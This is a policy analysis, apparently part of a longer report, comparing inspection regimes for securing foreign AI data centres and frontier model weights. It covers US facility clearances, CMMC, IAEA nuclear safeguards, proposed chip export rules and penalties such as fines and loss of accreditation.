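The United States already lets private companies hold classified information on their own premises, but they need a facility clearance first. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency examines each company's ownership, managers and safeguards. Mitch and colleagues note that contractors must report extensively on their security procedures. If a foreign company owns the contractor, the agency can require cleared US citizens to run the business in the owner's place.

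This would address many of the concerns about an operator like G42, but the company must be organised under US law and located in the United States or its territories. The rules also bar contractors from storing classified material abroad outside US government control. The US government relies on allied governments to clear and inspect their own companies under security agreements. That works when the ally is entitled to see the classified material, but a developer may also want to keep its weights from the host government.

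The standard for secure rooms, ICD 705, works abroad. A government official approves the construction plan before work begins, and inspectors examine the finished room. Depending on the country, the rules restrict who may build the room and call for cleared American guards or construction supervisors. Inspectors can check walls, doors, alarms and shielding this way.

An AI data centre is far larger than most secure rooms and needs constant maintenance by technicians who replace parts and contractors who service the cooling. ICD 705 is also written for rooms controlled by a US agency or its contractor, and it does not cover what the computers inside are calculating. It could be a model for inspecting one locked hall in a foreign building if an American tenant controlled the hall and its repairs.

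The Defense Department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for sensitive unclassified information, and began writing it into contracts in November 2025. Companies at the lowest level assess themselves against 15 requirements. The middle level has the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, the standard RAND includes in its SL3 benchmark. Many companies at this level need certification by an outside firm every three years. At the top level, government assessors check 24 more requirements.

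CMMC can apply to a foreign supplier because the contract imposes its requirements wherever the company is. Assessors can inspect accounts, networks and records, but the requirements are designed to protect documents on ordinary business systems. They do not limit how fast someone could copy out a terabyte of weights, and they do not cover the links between accelerators.

The Defense Department can also refuse to buy from a company that fails, but a foreign data centre with only private tenants has no such customer. A developer renting space there could create similar pressure by making its rent payments depend on the centre passing inspection. Government assessors, already used for the most sensitive work, would also suit frontier weights if the host state let them in.

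Mitch and colleagues could not tell which of the US regimes they studied produces the strongest security, because too little data on their results is public. These regimes are therefore better evidence of how to organise inspections than of how many thefts inspections prevent.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into sensitive sites in countries that may distrust one another. Under its safeguards, inspectors check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons. They count and weigh material, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect movement between visits.

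International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors get their right of entry from agreements that each state signs. States that accept an additional protocol give inspectors access to more places, sometimes at two hours' notice. A state can still reject individual inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in 2023. The IAEA has only a few hundred inspectors and can't force entry. If a state refuses access, the agency's board can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

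Argentina and Brazil also run a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to check the other's sites. The United States and a host state could copy this arrangement without waiting for a worldwide treaty, although the host might ask to inspect American data centres in return.

Counting chips resembles counting nuclear material because both are physical, expensive and hard to make, and a missing item leaves a gap in the records. The IAEA aims to detect diversion of the most readily usable weapons material within about a month, which is roughly how long 35,000 GB300-class chips take to complete a run of 10^26 operations (33 days). Monthly visits with good records might therefore expose a large unauthorised run at about the time it finished, though inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been doing.

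The comparison with IAEA inspections fails for stolen weights. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but copying a file leaves the original in place. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit link, so no practical schedule of visits would catch the theft in progress. IAEA safeguards were also not designed to stop thieves. Each state is responsible for protecting its nuclear material from theft, but a state that hosts weights may itself be the suspected thief.

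### Proposals for auditing data centres

In March 2026, US officials considered including site visits in a new chip export rule. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that, under the draft, companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their governments. Sites with up to 200,000 chips could also need visits from export control officials. Operators of small sites could avoid a licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the operator used software to prevent the chips from being joined into larger clusters. The draft did not cover model weights.

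Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the draft rule could reduce diversion and make the largest sites more secure. But Khan thought its worldwide licence requirement was too broad and raised concerns that Washington would use the rule to bargain with allies. The Commerce Department replied that it wanted to promote secure exports and was considering how to formalise the approach behind its Gulf deals. Those deals included investment in the United States, so the reply did little to answer Khan's concern. The department withdrew the draft about a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

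In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a more ambitious plan: an International AI Agency that would set common standards, monitor compliance and help member states share the benefits of AI. The agency would first compare companies' published promises with independent findings, then try remote monitoring. Physical audits would come last, with inspectors checking the chips' monitoring features for tampering.

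Belfield would enforce the plan through a Secure Chips Agreement. Each advanced chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would randomly check who held it. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the chips. This would give a host state a strong reason to admit inspectors, although it might see this as coercion by the countries that control the chip supply.

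Belfield answers three criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA:

- **Governments do not agree on the danger.** Belfield replies that many already see frontier AI as a possible national security problem, and that testing new models will provide better evidence. This might persuade governments to share test results, but it does not show that they would admit foreign inspectors.
- **AI is software, not a physical material.** Belfield agrees that a finished model is intangible, but points out that training one takes chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity. The reply works for finding training runs and fails for finding copied weights.
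- **The IAEA has failed.** Belfield cites assessments that it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and monitoring compliance. Even so, its record depends on states granting access, and a host state with something to hide could refuse.

As an alternative, Trager and colleagues propose that an international body certify whole countries rather than inspect individual data centres. Governments might accept this more easily because their own officials would do the inspecting. But certification would give a tenant worried about the host state much weaker evidence than a visit by outsiders.

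Companies have reason to fear that inspectors will leak their secrets. In one idea Belfield describes, an auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips and check whether they respond in time. The auditor would learn only whether a chip was busy, not what it was computing. For physical visits, Belfield accepts that the agency would need research and pilot projects to find procedures that do not reveal sensitive information.

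The burden on business is a further objection. Belfield expects oversight to affect only a few very large companies, for which compliance would be a small part of the cost of training. But BIS's November 2026 rule applies to customers renting the equivalent of about 760 H100 chips, so it affects many more companies. Sheppard Mullin found nothing in BIS's budget request to reduce licensing delays or improve guidance. Powers (2026) warns in *Mind the Gap* that the department is engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement. More inspectors would make compliance harder for honest operators if they couldn't find out beforehand what the inspectors would accept.

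The number of sites to inspect could also grow as developers learn to spread one training run across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors trying to rule out a secret run by a determined state might have to watch sites with only about 5,000 chips. Belfield acknowledges that advances in this kind of training would weaken the case for the proposed agency. An inspection programme for a few foreign sites that hold frontier weights would be far easier to staff than one meant to find every large training run in the world.

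### Penalties after a failed inspection

**Withdrawal of accreditation** is the most direct penalty and is easy for the government to announce. It hurts an operator that needs the certificate to win customers, but may have little effect on one with only private tenants, unless the tenants' contracts or the operator's chip licence require the certificate.

Even where the certificate matters, the threat of withdrawing it weakens as tenants come to depend on the site, as happened with Microsoft's GCC High. If an assessor finds a serious fault while a developer is serving millions of users from the site and no other data centre has room, the developer may side with the operator and ask for more time.

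Contracts can include smaller penalties that officials would be more willing to use. After a serious finding, the developer could stop loading new models, then remove its newest weights, and leave the site only if the operator still had not fixed the problem. The developer would need to reserve capacity elsewhere beforehand.

**A halt to chip deliveries** does the most harm while a site is still growing. An operator that has finished the first phase of a campus but not received chips for the second has a lot to lose. Once it has all the chips it wants, they keep working whatever the US government does, so the threat is weak until the operator needs replacements.

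The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could go beyond import restrictions in penalising countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule. It could require new chip licences, lower a country's status under US export controls, or temporarily ban exports to the companies involved. This gives a host government a reason to help inspectors, but it could also punish honest operators in that country. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for giving no country-by-country evidence for the restrictions it has already imposed.

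**Fines** for export violations rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, Kessler reported. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American chip equipment maker. That was the legal maximum in the case, but less than 1% of the cost of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. BIS can also collect much more easily from an American supplier than from a foreign operator with no business in the United States.

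**Liability for false statements** puts pressure on the people who sign the documents. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that lies to get federal money can owe three times the government's losses, and a whistleblower can receive a share. In 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations about its cybersecurity. It had given the Defense Department a security score of 104 out of 110, and a consultant later put the score at minus 142. It had also used an outside email host without making sure the host met a standard equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate.

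A foreign data centre paid only by private tenants claims no federal money, so the False Claims Act would rarely apply to it. Lying to BIS to get a licence is a separate offence, but prosecutors would still have to bring the defendant before an American court, and the United States has no extradition treaty with the UAE. A licence could require someone within reach of US courts, such as an American assessor or a senior employee of the tenant, to sign a statement every year. That person would have a strong reason to insist on seeing the evidence.

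Any of these penalties can disappear if the law changes or expires. Mitch and colleagues point out that CISA lost its power to enforce security standards at high-risk chemical sites in 2023 because Congress let the law expire. A developer's contract should therefore give the developer its own rights to inspect and leave the site, which would continue even if the government's licence conditions lapsed.

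Penalties cannot recover copied weights, so they protect weights only by deterring theft. A company may decide that stealing a model is not worth losing its certificate, its chip supply and several hundred million dollars, but a state that wants the model badly enough may accept those losses.
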